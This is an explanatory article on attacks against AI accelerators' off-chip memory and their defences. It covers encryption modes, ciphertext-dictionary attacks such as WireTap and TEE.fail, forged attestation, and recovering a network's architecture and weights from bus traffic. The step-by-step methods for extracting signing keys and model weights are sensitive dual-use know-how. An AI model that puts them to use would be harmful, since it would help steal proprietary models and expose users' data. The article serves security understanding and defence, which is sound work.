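# Snooping and tampering on an AI accelerator's memory bus: how off-chip data is encrypted and authenticated

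## What crosses the memory bus and who can reach it

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processor (GPU), one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) or the neural processing unit (NPU) in a phone. Most of the data it works on does not fit on the chip and is stored in DRAM, the dense, cheap memory that nearly every computer uses as main memory. The memory bus is the set of wires that carries commands, addresses and data between the chip and the DRAM. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to record or change what passes over these wires. To protect against this, the accelerator can use memory encryption, which makes data unreadable before it leaves the chip, and memory authentication, which checks returning data for tampering.

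### Why the data leaves the chip

A neural network is a chain of layers, each with its own stored numbers, called weights. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines it with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and passes a new array to the next layer. The arrays passed between layers are called feature maps, or activations. Feature maps and arrays of weights are both tensors. Training sets the weights, and inference runs the trained network on new input.

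A processor die has its own memory, SRAM, which is fast but takes far more silicon per bit than DRAM. For the Blackwell generation of data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists 126 MB for the L2 cache, the largest store on the chip, and at most 256 KB of faster memory inside each processing block. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, count 148 such blocks, each with a further 256 KB reserved for tensor arithmetic. Excluding registers, the total is about 200 MB.

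Weights are much bigger. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized language model with 27 billion weights, at 51.8 GiB with 16 bits per weight and 28.8 GiB with 8. Even the smaller version is about 150 times what the chip can hold. NVIDIA's compressed version of Kimi K3 (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a download of about 1.6 TB, more than 12,000 times the capacity of the L2 cache.

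Some accelerators keep weights in SRAM and spread the model over many chips. The Groq 3 LPU has 500 MB of SRAM per chip, according to the hardware news site Wccftech, so Kimi K3 in this form would fill 3,200 of them. Feature maps then travel between chips, which exposes the wires connecting them.

### One layer, from DRAM to the chip and back

A layer rarely fits on the chip whole, so the accelerator processes it in tiles, which are rectangular pieces of a tensor. The memory controller, the circuit at the edge of the die that runs the bus, reads a tile of weights and the matching tile of the input feature map. The arithmetic units multiply and add, keeping their partial sums on the chip. The controller writes each finished output tile to DRAM, and the next layer reads its input from those addresses. NVIDIA describes the same sequence for its 2026 Rubin GPU, where one kernel (a program running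 on the GPU) writes activations to memory and the next kernel reads them.

During inference, the accelerator only reads weights, but it writes feature maps and reads them back. This pattern is very regular, and *GuardNN*, an early secure-accelerator design, relies on accelerators typically writing a layer's output features to DRAM the same number of times (*GuardNN*, 2020). Feature maps small enough to stay in the cache never cross the bus, and neither do weights that the chip reuses before discarding them.

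Language models produce their output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step needs the weights again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all earlier tokens that the accelerator computes from the user's prompt and the model's output. At the maximum rate of Rubin's memory, 22 TB/s, the 16-bit weights of a 27-billion-parameter model cross the bus in about 2.5 milliseconds, so an eavesdropper who misses them can soon try again. Seeing all of Kimi K3's weights would take longer, because the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token (here 16 of 896).

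### What the bus shows

DRAM stores bits in banks, each a grid of rows and columns. To access data, the controller first sends an activate command that opens one row of one bank, then a read or write command that specifies a column. The data follows after a known delay. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) uses DDR4-2400 memory as its example, where 32 wires carry addresses and 64 carry data. Each read fetches 64 bytes in eight transfers. A probe on these wires can pick up four kinds of information.

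| Signal | What it carries | Example during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Whether the request is a read or a write | Reads only: probably weights |
| Address | Bank, row and column | The region where one tensor starts and ends |
| Data | The stored values | The weights or activations themselves |
| Time | The moment of each request | How long one layer takes |

Encryption hides the data on the memory bus but leaves the access pattern (the sequence of addresses, request types and times) readable. Lee, Jung and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf DRAM interfaces do not support encrypted addresses, since the memory would need decryption logic inside it.

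### How the memory connects to the processor

DDR memory, the usual main memory in servers and PCs, comes on modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard. The bus runs through the board and the socket, so it is the easiest kind to tap. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the module and the socket, can copy or alter the signals. Lee, Jung and colleagues attached one to a production system with an Intel processor.

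LPDDR is low-power memory common in phones and edge devices (devices such as cameras and cars that run a model where the data is produced). Most consumer graphics cards use GDDR. Manufacturers usually solder both types to the board, close to the processor. This leaves no socket for an interposer, so an adversary has to reach the traces on the board or remove the memory package. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) still assumes an adversary who snoops on the GDDR bus, arguing that owners and thieves can have physical access to an edge device for as long as they like.

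High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies inside the same package as the processor. A silicon interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, connects the stack to the processor. It is unrelated to the spying device also called an interposer. Each stack has a data path 1,024 bits wide, or 2,048 in HBM4, the newest generation. NVIDIA's B200 has eight stacks. None of the wires between the stacks and the processor reaches the circuit board, which is why some designs leave HBM unencrypted.

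### Passive and active adversaries

A passive adversary records the traffic and changes nothing. An active adversary interferes with it, and has four basic moves:

- alter the data, for instance by flipping bits of a weight on its way to the chip;
- move it, by answering a read of one address with genuine data from another;
- replay it, by answering with what the same address held earlier;
- drop it, by suppressing a write.

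A dropped write has much the same effect as a replay, because the next read returns the old value. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of attacks that exploit physical leakage, notes that passive attacks are hard to detect, while active ones often leave traces.

Most papers on secure accelerators treat the die, including its arithmetic units, caches and control logic, as secure and everything outside it as open to the adversary. *SeDA* (2025) and *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) both make this assumption, and *MGX* (2020) explicitly treats the host processor, the CPU that sends the accelerator its work, as untrusted too. *SEALing* instead treats the DRAM chips as secure and only the bus as exposed. *SparseLock* (2023) places the CPU and accelerator together in one trusted package, and its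 adversaries include a hostile operating system as well as a person with a probe.

Lee, Jung and colleagues name two groups who could tap the memory bus: insiders, such as employees of a cloud provider, and device owners who want something that the maker has locked inside. A purely remote attacker cannot tap the bus. The cost of equipment used to limit the number of possible attackers further. In 2019, the one signal analyser that Lee, Jung and colleagues priced for purchase cost $170,000, and others rented for $6,500 a month or more. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that researchers could inspect all the memory traffic of a DDR5 server with equipment that cost under $1,000.

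However, the trust boundary assumed in research is not a vendor guarantee. In response to that attack, AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of its server protection and that it plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement also kept such attacks out of scope.

### Attacks that do not use the bus

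Several other attacks aim at the same secrets, and memory encryption and authentication help against only some of them.

DRAM keeps its contents for a short while after the power goes off, and for longer when it is cold. A cold-boot attacker exploits this by restarting the machine abnormally, or moving the memory to another machine, and then reading what remains. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which researchers rebuilt a working neural network from the memory of a commercial edge device. The attacker gets a snapshot of the data, but not the sequence of requests that a bus recording contains. Encryption also defeats this attack, as long as the key is not stored in the same DRAM.

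Rowhammer lets an attacker without physical access flip bits in DRAM by running a program that accesses neighbouring rows very frequently. In one experiment in the survey by Lee, Ashok and colleagues, flipping about 20 chosen bits in a network's weights took no more than 100 seconds. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer on GPUs for privilege escalation, and *GPUThor* (2026) targets GPUs whose memory has error-correcting codes. A good authentication check catches both Rowhammer flips, which are possible only in vulnerable cells, and tampering by an active adversary on the bus, who can substitute any value.

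Power and electromagnetic attacks measure the processor's current draw and radio emissions, which vary with the data inside the chip. The chip has to compute on unencrypted data, so encrypting the bus does not stop these attacks, and *SeDA*, *MGX* and the 2026 co-design paper all exclude them. *MGX* justifies the exclusion by arguing that recovering weights accurately this way would be far harder than recovering a short cryptographic key. That argument was reasonable in 2020, but Mohammadi and colleagues report that an attack named BarraCUDA has since extracted the weights of convolutional layers (a type common in image recognition) from the emissions of NVIDIA GPUs.

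The last neighbouring link is PCIe, which connects the accelerator to its host computer. Models and prompts arrive over PCIe, so it carries many of the same secrets as the memory bus, but it has separate wires, its own protocol and its own encryption. It is also slower, moving up to 256 GB/s on Rubin, less than an eightieth of the HBM rate. Protecting one link does not protect the other, because the accelerator decrypts what arrives over PCIe and then writes it to its own memory.

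### What is at stake

The weights are the most obvious target. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model such as GPT-4 costs over $100 million, and whoever copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training. Stolen weights can also reveal parts of the training data, which models sometimes retain, and make it easier to craft inputs that fool the model. Open models such as Qwen and Kimi K3 have no secret weights to steal. Papers disagree on whether the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, also needs protection. *MGX* treats it as public, while *SparseLock* tries to hide it.

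User data is at risk whether or not the model is public. A medical scan enters the first layer as a plain array of numbers, and later feature maps and the KV cache derive from the user's input.

Tampering can corrupt a network's output. Networks tolerate small random errors, but an attacker who chooses the right bits needs to flip very few. In one study that Lee, Ashok and colleagues describe, 10 to 20 flipped bits reduced a network to random guessing. In another, 30 flips made an object detector report a chair in a picture of a person and a horse. These methods require full knowledge of the model, so an attacker may first have to steal a proprietary one. An inference accelerator does not normally update its weights, so a corrupted weight affects every later request until somebody reloads the model.

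Three security goals follow from these threats.

- **Confidentiality** means that the adversary cannot learn the data. Someone who records the bus while a hospital's accelerator classifies a scan cannot reconstruct the scan.
- **Integrity** means that the chip detects data that it did not itself write to that address. If someone changes a weight from 0.1 to −0.2 on the bus, the chip notices and stops.
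- **Freshness** means that a read returns the latest value written. If someone puts the previous patient's feature map back at the address where it once stood, the chip rejects it, although every bit is genuine.

Many papers treat freshness as part of integrity, but a check can confirm that data has not been modified without confirming that it is the latest version. Cryptography cannot secure availability here, the assurance that the machine keeps working, because anyone who can reach the wires can also cut them.

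### Keys, tags and trusted execution

Nearly all these designs use AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, as their cipher. AES uses a secret key *K* to turn a 128-bit block of plaintext *P* into a 128-bit block of ciphertext *C* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*P*). The same key decrypts the ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without it. But AES is deterministic, so encrypting the same block under the same key always gives the same result. Much of the security of an encrypted memory therefore depends on the designer's choice of mode of operation, the rule for applying AES to more than one block.

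The encryption key stays on the chip, in a register that software cannot read. An engine between the caches and the memory controller encrypts data before it goes out on the bus and decrypts it when it comes back, so the arithmetic units work on plaintext.

To detect tampering, the chip computes an authentication tag, a short checksum that depends on a secret key, and stores it in DRAM with the data. When the chip reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. In the usual construction, described by Xiong, Ke and colleagues in *SecNDP*, the tag covers the data, its address and a version number that changes with every write. An adversary without the key has a negligible chance of producing a valid tag for altered data.

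Memory protection of this kind is usually one part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs for CPUs, and NVIDIA offers the equivalent for GPUs under the name confidential computing. TEEs are meant for customers who rent computers they do not control, and these customers need evidence that the remote machine really is a TEE. Attestation provides that evidence. The chip signs a report of what the hardware is and what software it runs, using a private key that its manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the signature before sending the model or data. If the signing key passes through DRAM and an adversary on the bus recovers it, the adversary can sign a false report, and customers will send their secrets to an unprotected machine.

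## Encrypting the data: what each mode hides and reveals

AES is deterministic, so if a chip encrypted each 16-byte block using only the key, every all-zero block in memory would look the same on the bus, and an observer could pick out the empty parts of a feature map without decrypting anything. The two usual modes for memory avoid this by mixing the address into the encryption. AES-XTS adds only the address, while counter mode also adds a version number that changes with every write. Accelerators constantly write to the same addresses, and AES-XTS reveals when a block is rewritten with the same data, while counter mode hides it.

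Both modes use XOR (⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XORing a string with the same value twice restores the original.

### AES-XTS

AES-XTS encrypts a block *P* as

*C* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where *T*, the tweak, is a 16-byte value that depends on the address. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) explains that its server chips produce the tweak by encrypting the physical address under a separate key. To read the block back, the chip computes the same tweak and reverses the steps: *P* = *D*<sub>*K*</sub>(*C* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*, where *D* is AES decryption. Two all-zero blocks at different addresses have different tweaks, so their ciphertexts look unrelated.

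This mode needs no extra storage because the chip already holds the keys, each memory request includes the address, and the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext. Encrypting Kimi K3 this way adds nothing to its 1.6 TB, and a read fetches only the data.

The drawback is a delay, because AES cannot start decrypting a block before the block arrives. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, so an engine that performs one round per cycle at 1 GHz would add about 10 nanoseconds to every read. This slows a CPU that is waiting for a single value. An accelerator can request whole tiles ahead of time, so its performance depends much less on a short fixed delay than on how many blocks its AES engines can process per second.

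AMD's servers use the same construction. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the Milan generation used AES-128 in XEX mode, the basis of the XTS standard, and processors from Genoa onwards can use AES-256-XTS. The longer key is harder to guess, but it does not change how the mode encrypts repeated values.

### Counter mode

In counter mode, the data never passes through AES. The chip encrypts a value that it will never use again, and XORs the result, called the pad, with the data. *MGX* writes this with *U* for the plaintext and *V* for the ciphertext:

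*V* = *U* ⊕ AES<sub>*k*</sub>(address || version number)

The symbol || joins the two numbers end to end into one longer number. Decryption is the same operation, since XORing *V* with the pad gives *U* again.

The pad does not depend on the data, so the AES engine can start computing it as soon as the memory controller sends the read command. DRAM typically needs tens of nanoseconds to open a row and return its contents. By then the pad is ready, and only the XOR remains. This works only if the chip has the version number when the read begins. A design that keeps version numbers in DRAM has to fetch them too, although *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* avoids a separate access by storing each number in the same memory line as its data.

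Each write raises the version number and so produces a new pad. If the chip writes zero to one address a thousand times, the observer sees a thousand unrelated ciphertexts and cannot tell that the value stayed the same.

### When a pad repeats

Counter mode fails badly if the chip uses a pad twice. Suppose it writes the byte 3A (in hexadecimal) to an address and later overwrites it with 3C, using the pad 91 both times.

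| | First write | Second write | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 3A | 3C | 06 |
| Pad | 91 | 91 | 00 |
| Ciphertext | AB | AD | 06 |

The observer sees AB and AD and XORs them. The pad cancels out, leaving 06, which is the XOR of the two plaintexts. Anyone who knows that the first plaintext byte was 3A can compute both the second and the pad.

Neural networks make this worse because their data contains many zeros. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and the background of a medical scan is often black. Where one plaintext is zero, the XOR is the other plaintext. If two patients' scans were encrypted with the same pads, the observer could read the second scan wherever the first was black.

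Pads can repeat if the version number overflows and restarts from zero. If an accelerator generates a token every 2.5 milliseconds and overwrites a buffer once per token, a 16-bit version number would run out in under three minutes. A 32-bit number would last about four months, and a 56-bit number more than five million years. *MGX* notes that the chip has to change the key before the number reaches its maximum. Pads also repeat if a restart resets the version numbers but not the key, or if an active adversary puts an old version number back into DRAM and the chip counts up from there. A designer can rule out all of these cases. Many addresses can share one version number, because the address makes their pads different.

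### The ciphertext dictionary

With AES-XTS, the same plaintext at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same, so ciphertexts repeat in normal operation. Intel's paper calls the method a codebook and says that each 64-byte line of memory contains four independent codebooks, one per 16-byte block.

This lets an observer build a dictionary. They wait for the machine to write a known value to some address, or cause it to do so, and record the ciphertext. If the same ciphertext later appears at that address, they can look up the value. A block can hold 2<sup>128</sup> different values, but the observer needs entries only for those that occur. Two entries are enough for a block that holds a yes-or-no flag and otherwise constant data.

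The dictionary is valid for one address and one key. Intel's main memory key changes when the machine restarts, and AMD gives each virtual machine its own, so an attacker has to build the dictionary and use it within the same session. SGX, Intel's older TEE, makes this easier because it encrypts all enclaves, which are isolated parts of a program, under one key. An attacker's own enclave can therefore write known values to an address that a victim's enclave uses later.

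Some attacks work without the attacker knowing any of the encrypted values. *CipherGuard* (2025), which proposes a compiler-based defence, describes cryptographic code that swaps two variables if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Programmers write the code so that both cases take the same time. But with deterministic encryption, the ciphertexts change if the variables are swapped and stay the same if they aren't, which reveals the bit.

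Software can make the dictionary harder to build by adding random bytes to each block. According to Intel's paper, adding them once just makes the dictionary bigger, and changing them on every write takes extra storage. For tensors, four random bytes in every 16-byte block would use up a quarter of the memory's capacity and bandwidth.

### Which accelerator data repeats

Weights are the least exposed data during inference because the accelerator writes them only once, when it loads the model. Each address then returns the same ciphertext on every read, so recording it a second time reveals nothing new. An attacker who could make the machine load weights of their choice, at the same addresses and under the same key, could check whether a service runs a particular open model. They could not realistically work out unknown weights, because each block holds eight 16-bit weights and a guess must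 match all eight exactly.

All-zero blocks are an exception if software clears the memory before loading the model, because the observer then sees the ciphertext of an all-zero block at every address. If the network is pruned, meaning its developers have set many weights to zero, the observer can tell which blocks contain only zeros. Training also exposes more than inference does, because the accelerator rewrites the weights after each update and the observer can see which blocks did not change.

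Feature maps are much more exposed. An accelerator normally reuses its buffers, so it writes each input's values to the same addresses as the previous input's. If a hospital submits the same scan twice, the ciphertexts match, provided the arithmetic gives bit-identical results. The ciphertexts of two different scans with the same black corner match in part. An observer who is also a user of the service can submit chosen inputs, build a dictionary of their ciphertexts at the first layer, and use it to recognise those inputs later. If the model is public, the observer can also compute the feature maps of later layers and add them to the dictionary.

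How much this reveals depends on how often a whole block repeats. Sixteen 8-bit activations fit in a block. If each is zero half the time, independently of the others, all 16 are zero in only one block in 65,536. If each is zero 90% of the time, all 16 are zero in about 19% of blocks. Zeros in real feature maps tend to cluster, for example where an image has a plain background, so the true rate is probably higher than these estimates.

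Values from a small set are the easiest target. A language model receives its prompt as token numbers, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. If a block held one token number and constant padding, a dictionary with 100,000 entries would decode every prompt that passed through that address. Four token numbers per block would give 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and the attacker could recognise only common phrases. How much the same cipher reveals therefore depends heavily on how software lays out its data.

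Two experiments on neural networks suggest that attackers can exploit these leaks in practice. *CipherSteal* recovered users' inputs from the pattern of encrypted writes. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used ciphertext to generate weights for the victim's network that reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data. The attack required neither the network's structure nor valid inputs for it. Weights are therefore only partly protected by never being rewritten, because the traffic that the network produces also carries information about them.

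Both experiments attacked neural networks inside TEEs, with a malicious host observing the ciphertext, and neither tapped an accelerator's memory bus. An accelerator writes only finished tiles to DRAM, which should reveal less to an observer, though how much less is unclear.

### Why server processors use AES-XTS anyway

Intel's first version of SGX, for PCs, avoided this problem by keeping a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of protected memory, so the ciphertext changed on every write. To check that the version numbers were current, the chip used a tree of check values in DRAM, with the root stored on the chip. The first SGX could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory.

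That was enough for a password manager, but cloud customers wanted to protect whole applications. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why the design did not scale. Keeping more of the tree's top level on the die increases protected memory only in proportion. Each level added to the tree multiplies protected memory by eight, but can require another memory access when the chip reads data. Going from 512 MB to 1 TB would take four more levels, and the version numbers alone would fill 112 GB of that terabyte.

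Intel removed the version numbers and the tree from the server version and switched to AES-XTS. Encryption then added only a small delay per access and could protect up to 1 TB.

| | Client SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Largest encrypted memory | 512 MB | 1 TB |
| Same value, same address, second write | New ciphertext | Same ciphertext |
| Attacker who sees the ciphertext once | Learns nothing | Learns nothing |
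| Attacker who watches the bus over time | Learns nothing from the data | Can build a dictionary |
| Altered or replayed data on the bus | Chip detects it | Chip does not detect it |

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their comparison that Intel's server version keeps data confidential only from an adversary who sees the ciphertext once, not from one who can watch it change as the system updates the data. It protects against someone who steals a memory module or carries out a cold-boot attack, but not against someone with an interposer.

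Other vendors made a similar choice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a general trend towards TEEs with very low overhead, even if they are less resistant to physical attacks. Client SGX has since been discontinued. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) attributes this partly to performance and does not expect a robust hardware fix soon. Accelerators may have an easier solution than CPUs, because their writes are regular enough that the chip can often work out the version numbers itself.

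### WireTap and TEE.fail

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used ciphertext dictionaries to steal attestation keys from servers. Their first attack, WireTap, targeted SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts. The researchers slowed the bus so that old equipment could keep up (to 1,333 million transfers per second, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight*, 2025). They also flushed the processor's cache to force the enclave's data onto the bus, and they obtained the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

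Each SGX machine has its own key, so stealing one does not expose the others. But a remote customer cannot tell when a report was signed with a stolen key. Whoever holds the key can vouch for an enclave that does not exist, and every service that accepts reports from genuine Intel machines will accept the forged report too.

TEE.fail, the DDR5 attack that Intel and AMD responded to, followed in October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues developed it and demonstrated it on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too. The equipment again cost under $1,000, and the researchers assembled the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack also lowered the memory clock, according to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*.

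The interposer could observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight DDR5 modules, or 16 channels, before it enables SGX or TDX. The researchers worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the channels, then changed the operating system so that the data they wanted went through the channel they were watching. The attacker therefore needs control of the operating system as well as physical access, both of which a machine's owner has. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) cites a figure of three minutes for the attack.

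The target on Intel machines was the Provisioning Certification Key, which is near the top of the chain of trust. It uses ECDSA, a standard signature scheme. To sign a message, ECDSA picks a secret random number *k* and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. The code processes *k* a few bits at a time. With four bits, for example, it first builds a table of 16 points, then uses each group of four bits to select one.

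The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts that correspond to the table's entries. They then watched which entry the code selected at each step, and every match gave them the next few bits of *k*. A single signature was enough. In ECDSA, a signature consists of two public numbers *r* and *s*, with

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* is a hash of the message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. Once *k* is known, *d* is the only unknown left, and *d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*. The attack never decrypts the private key in memory or breaks AES. It only has to recognise a small number of repeated values.

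With this key, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. The machine had Intel's fully trusted status at the time. Protecting only the attestation software would not have been enough, because they also took a private key directly from an enclave of Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the master key shared by all the network's validators.

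AMD's processors had a newer defence called ciphertext hiding. The memory controller blocks the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. This stops dictionary attacks by software, but a probe on the wires can still read the ciphertext. Using such a probe, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on Zen 5.

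### How a stolen CPU key affects GPUs

TEE.fail affected GPUs because of how customers check them. It did not tap a GPU's memory or break any encryption on a GPU. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential computing mode can produce its own signed report, but it has to work with a CPU that also supports confidential computing. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected cloud clusters, explains that the CPU is the trust anchor for attestation in this arrangement. The customer relies on the CPU's report to know that the software controlling the GPU is genuine.

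An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report but still needs one from the GPU. The researchers took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

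This is worse for a customer than a tapped memory bus, because the attacker can read the weights and prompts in plaintext without an interposer on the GPU or a dictionary for its tensors. Better encryption of the accelerator's memory would not help, since the accelerator doing the work may have no protection switched on.

### What the vendors replied

Intel responded to WireTap by saying that such attacks are outside the protection AES-XTS offers, and referred to its 2021 paper. It said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Intel and AMD still treated physical attacks as out of scope after TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

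Intel's position is at least consistent, since the 2021 paper described this exact weakness. Asad and colleagues defend the same boundary for AMD. They argue that customers trust the cloud company to guard the hardware, even though they do not trust its hypervisor, and that the attacks confirm that physical access belongs outside the threat model. That is reasonable for a large, physically secure data centre, but not for blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, where the TEE is supposed to keep out the machine's owner. Keysight also argues that excluding physical attacks made sense only while the equipment for them was very expensive.

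WireTap proposes several countermeasures, including nondeterministic encryption, more randomness in each block and faster buses. Faster buses look like the weakest of these, since the move to DDR5 did not stop TEE.fail. Intel's optional integrity mode does not solve the problem either. It adds an authentication tag to each line of memory but keeps AES-XTS, and Intel's 2026 paper rates the mode's confidentiality against physical attacks as only partial.

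With no new hardware expected soon, some services now try to verify where a machine is. Intel suggests that, during attestation, owners identify the machines they control. Sakurai's proposal works across vendors. An organisation signs the unique identifier of each of its CPUs, and the customer compares it with the identifier in the attestation report. On a TDX machine, this extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The check would expose a machine in an attacker's home, even one with a stolen key, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to a particular CPU. It does not protect against an employee who can open the server in the data centre.

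## Addresses, request types and timing: what encrypted traffic still tells

An ordinary memory chip cannot decrypt commands, so addresses, request types and timing stay visible even when the data is encrypted. Addresses are also easier to record than data. Hu, Liang and colleagues note in *DeepSniffer* that the address wires of GDDR5 graphics memory run at a lower frequency than its data wires.

Scrambling the addresses with a secret but fixed mapping does not help much. If the chip writes a feature map and reads it back later, both requests go to the same scrambled address, so an observer can match them without knowing the original address. Such matches can be enough to work out the architecture of an image-recognition network. With some language models, the addresses could reveal the user's text.

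### From a recording to an architecture

Hua, Zhang and Suh demonstrated the architecture attack in 2018 on accelerators for convolutional networks. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava explain how it works in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker has physical access to the device, knows the network's inputs and outputs, and records every memory request without interfering. The accelerator runs one layer at a time.

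The attacker starts by finding where each layer ends. Each layer reads the feature map that the previous one wrote to DRAM, so the first read of a freshly written address shows that a new layer has begun. This pattern is called a read-after-write dependency. Between two such boundaries, the attacker counts three groups of addresses:

- those that the chip writes, which hold the output;
- those that it reads after an earlier layer wrote them, which hold the input;
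- those that it only ever reads, which hold the weights.

These sizes constrain the layer's dimensions. The input of a convolutional layer is a stack of *d*<sub>in</sub> square images, each *w*<sub>in</sub> values wide. The layer slides a small square filter, *f* values wide and as deep as the stack, across the images and computes one output value at each stop. Every filter produces one output image, so *d*<sub>out</sub> filters produce *d*<sub>out</sub> images, each *w*<sub>out</sub> wide. The stride *s* is the distance between stops, and the padding *p* is the number of zeros that the layer adds to the width of the image, counting both sides. This gives four equations:

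input size = *w*<sub>in</sub><sup>2</sup> × *d*<sub>in</sub>

output size = *w*<sub>out</sub><sup>2</sup> × *d*<sub>out</sub>

number of weights = *f*<sup>2</sup> × *d*<sub>in</sub> × *d*<sub>out</sub>

*w*<sub>out</sub> = (*w*<sub>in</sub> − *f* + *p*)/*s* + 1

Many layers also shrink their output by pooling, which replaces each small group of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. Pooling adds a few more unknowns. The attacker looks for whole-number solutions, starting with the first layer, whose input size they know. At each later layer, they discard any solution that does not fit the previous layer's output. They then train every remaining architecture and keep the most accurate one.

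### A worked example

Suppose that one layer has 200,704 bytes of input, 73,728 bytes of weights and 401,408 bytes of output, with one byte per value. These sizes fit a very ordinary layer, which takes 64 images of 56 × 56 and applies 128 filters of 3 × 3 to produce 128 images of 56 × 56:

56<sup>2</sup> × 64 = 200,704

3<sup>2</sup> × 64 × 128 = 73,728

56<sup>2</sup> × 128 = 401,408

The fourth equation also holds with a stride of 1 and one zero of padding on each side of the image, since (56 − 3 + 2)/1 + 1 = 56.

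However, other layers have exactly the same sizes. Liu and colleagues assume that the stride is no larger than the filter, that the filter is at most half as wide as the input, and that the padding is smaller than the filter. Even with these limits, and without pooling, the equations have ten solutions. Timing can rule out six of them, leaving four. The six have output images at least twice as wide, and a convolutional layer uses each weight once for every position in an output image, so they need at least four times as many multiplications.

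| Input | Filter | Stride | Padding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 × 64 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 2 | 56 × 56 × 128 |
| 112 × 112 × 16 | 6 × 6 | 2 | 4 | 56 × 56 × 128 |
| 224 × 224 × 4 | 12 × 12 | 4 | 8 | 56 × 56 × 128 |
| 448 × 448 × 1 | 24 × 24 | 8 | 16 | 56 × 56 × 128 |

Each of these needs 231 million multiplications, so timing does little to distinguish them, and the attacker has to look at the neighbouring layers. If the previous layer produced 64 images of 56 × 56, only the first row fits. If the previous layer is ambiguous too, the attacker has to keep several combinations and hope that a later layer rules out the wrong ones. The attacker can also treat filters as large as 12 × 12 as unlikely, because designers rarely use them.

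The attacker may also have to guess the precision. If each value took two bytes, no layer with square images and filters would fit these sizes. If each took four, the sizes would also fit a layer that turns 16 images of 56 × 56 into 128 images of 28 × 28, although that layer would need only a sixteenth as many multiplications.

### Weights from skipped zeros

The sizes reveal nothing about the weights' values. But ReLU produces many zeros in feature maps, and some accelerators save bandwidth by writing only the non-zero values to DRAM. The number of writes then depends on the data, and Hua, Zhang and Suh used that dependence to recover weights. The attacker needs to see only the write requests, but must also be able to choose the network's inputs.

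The principle is easiest to see with an input that is zero everywhere except for one corner pixel, which has the value *x*. If the layer has no padding, each filter covers that pixel at only one stop, where a single weight *w* multiplies it. The output at that stop is

max(0, *wx* + *b*)

where *b* is the filter's bias, a constant that the layer adds to each output. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and *b* is −0.6. As long as *x* is below 3, the output is zero and the accelerator does not write it. Once *x* rises above 3, an extra write appears on the bus. The attacker now knows that 3*w* + *b* = 0, so *w* = −*b*/3. They can then move on to neighbouring pixels and work through the rest of the filter.

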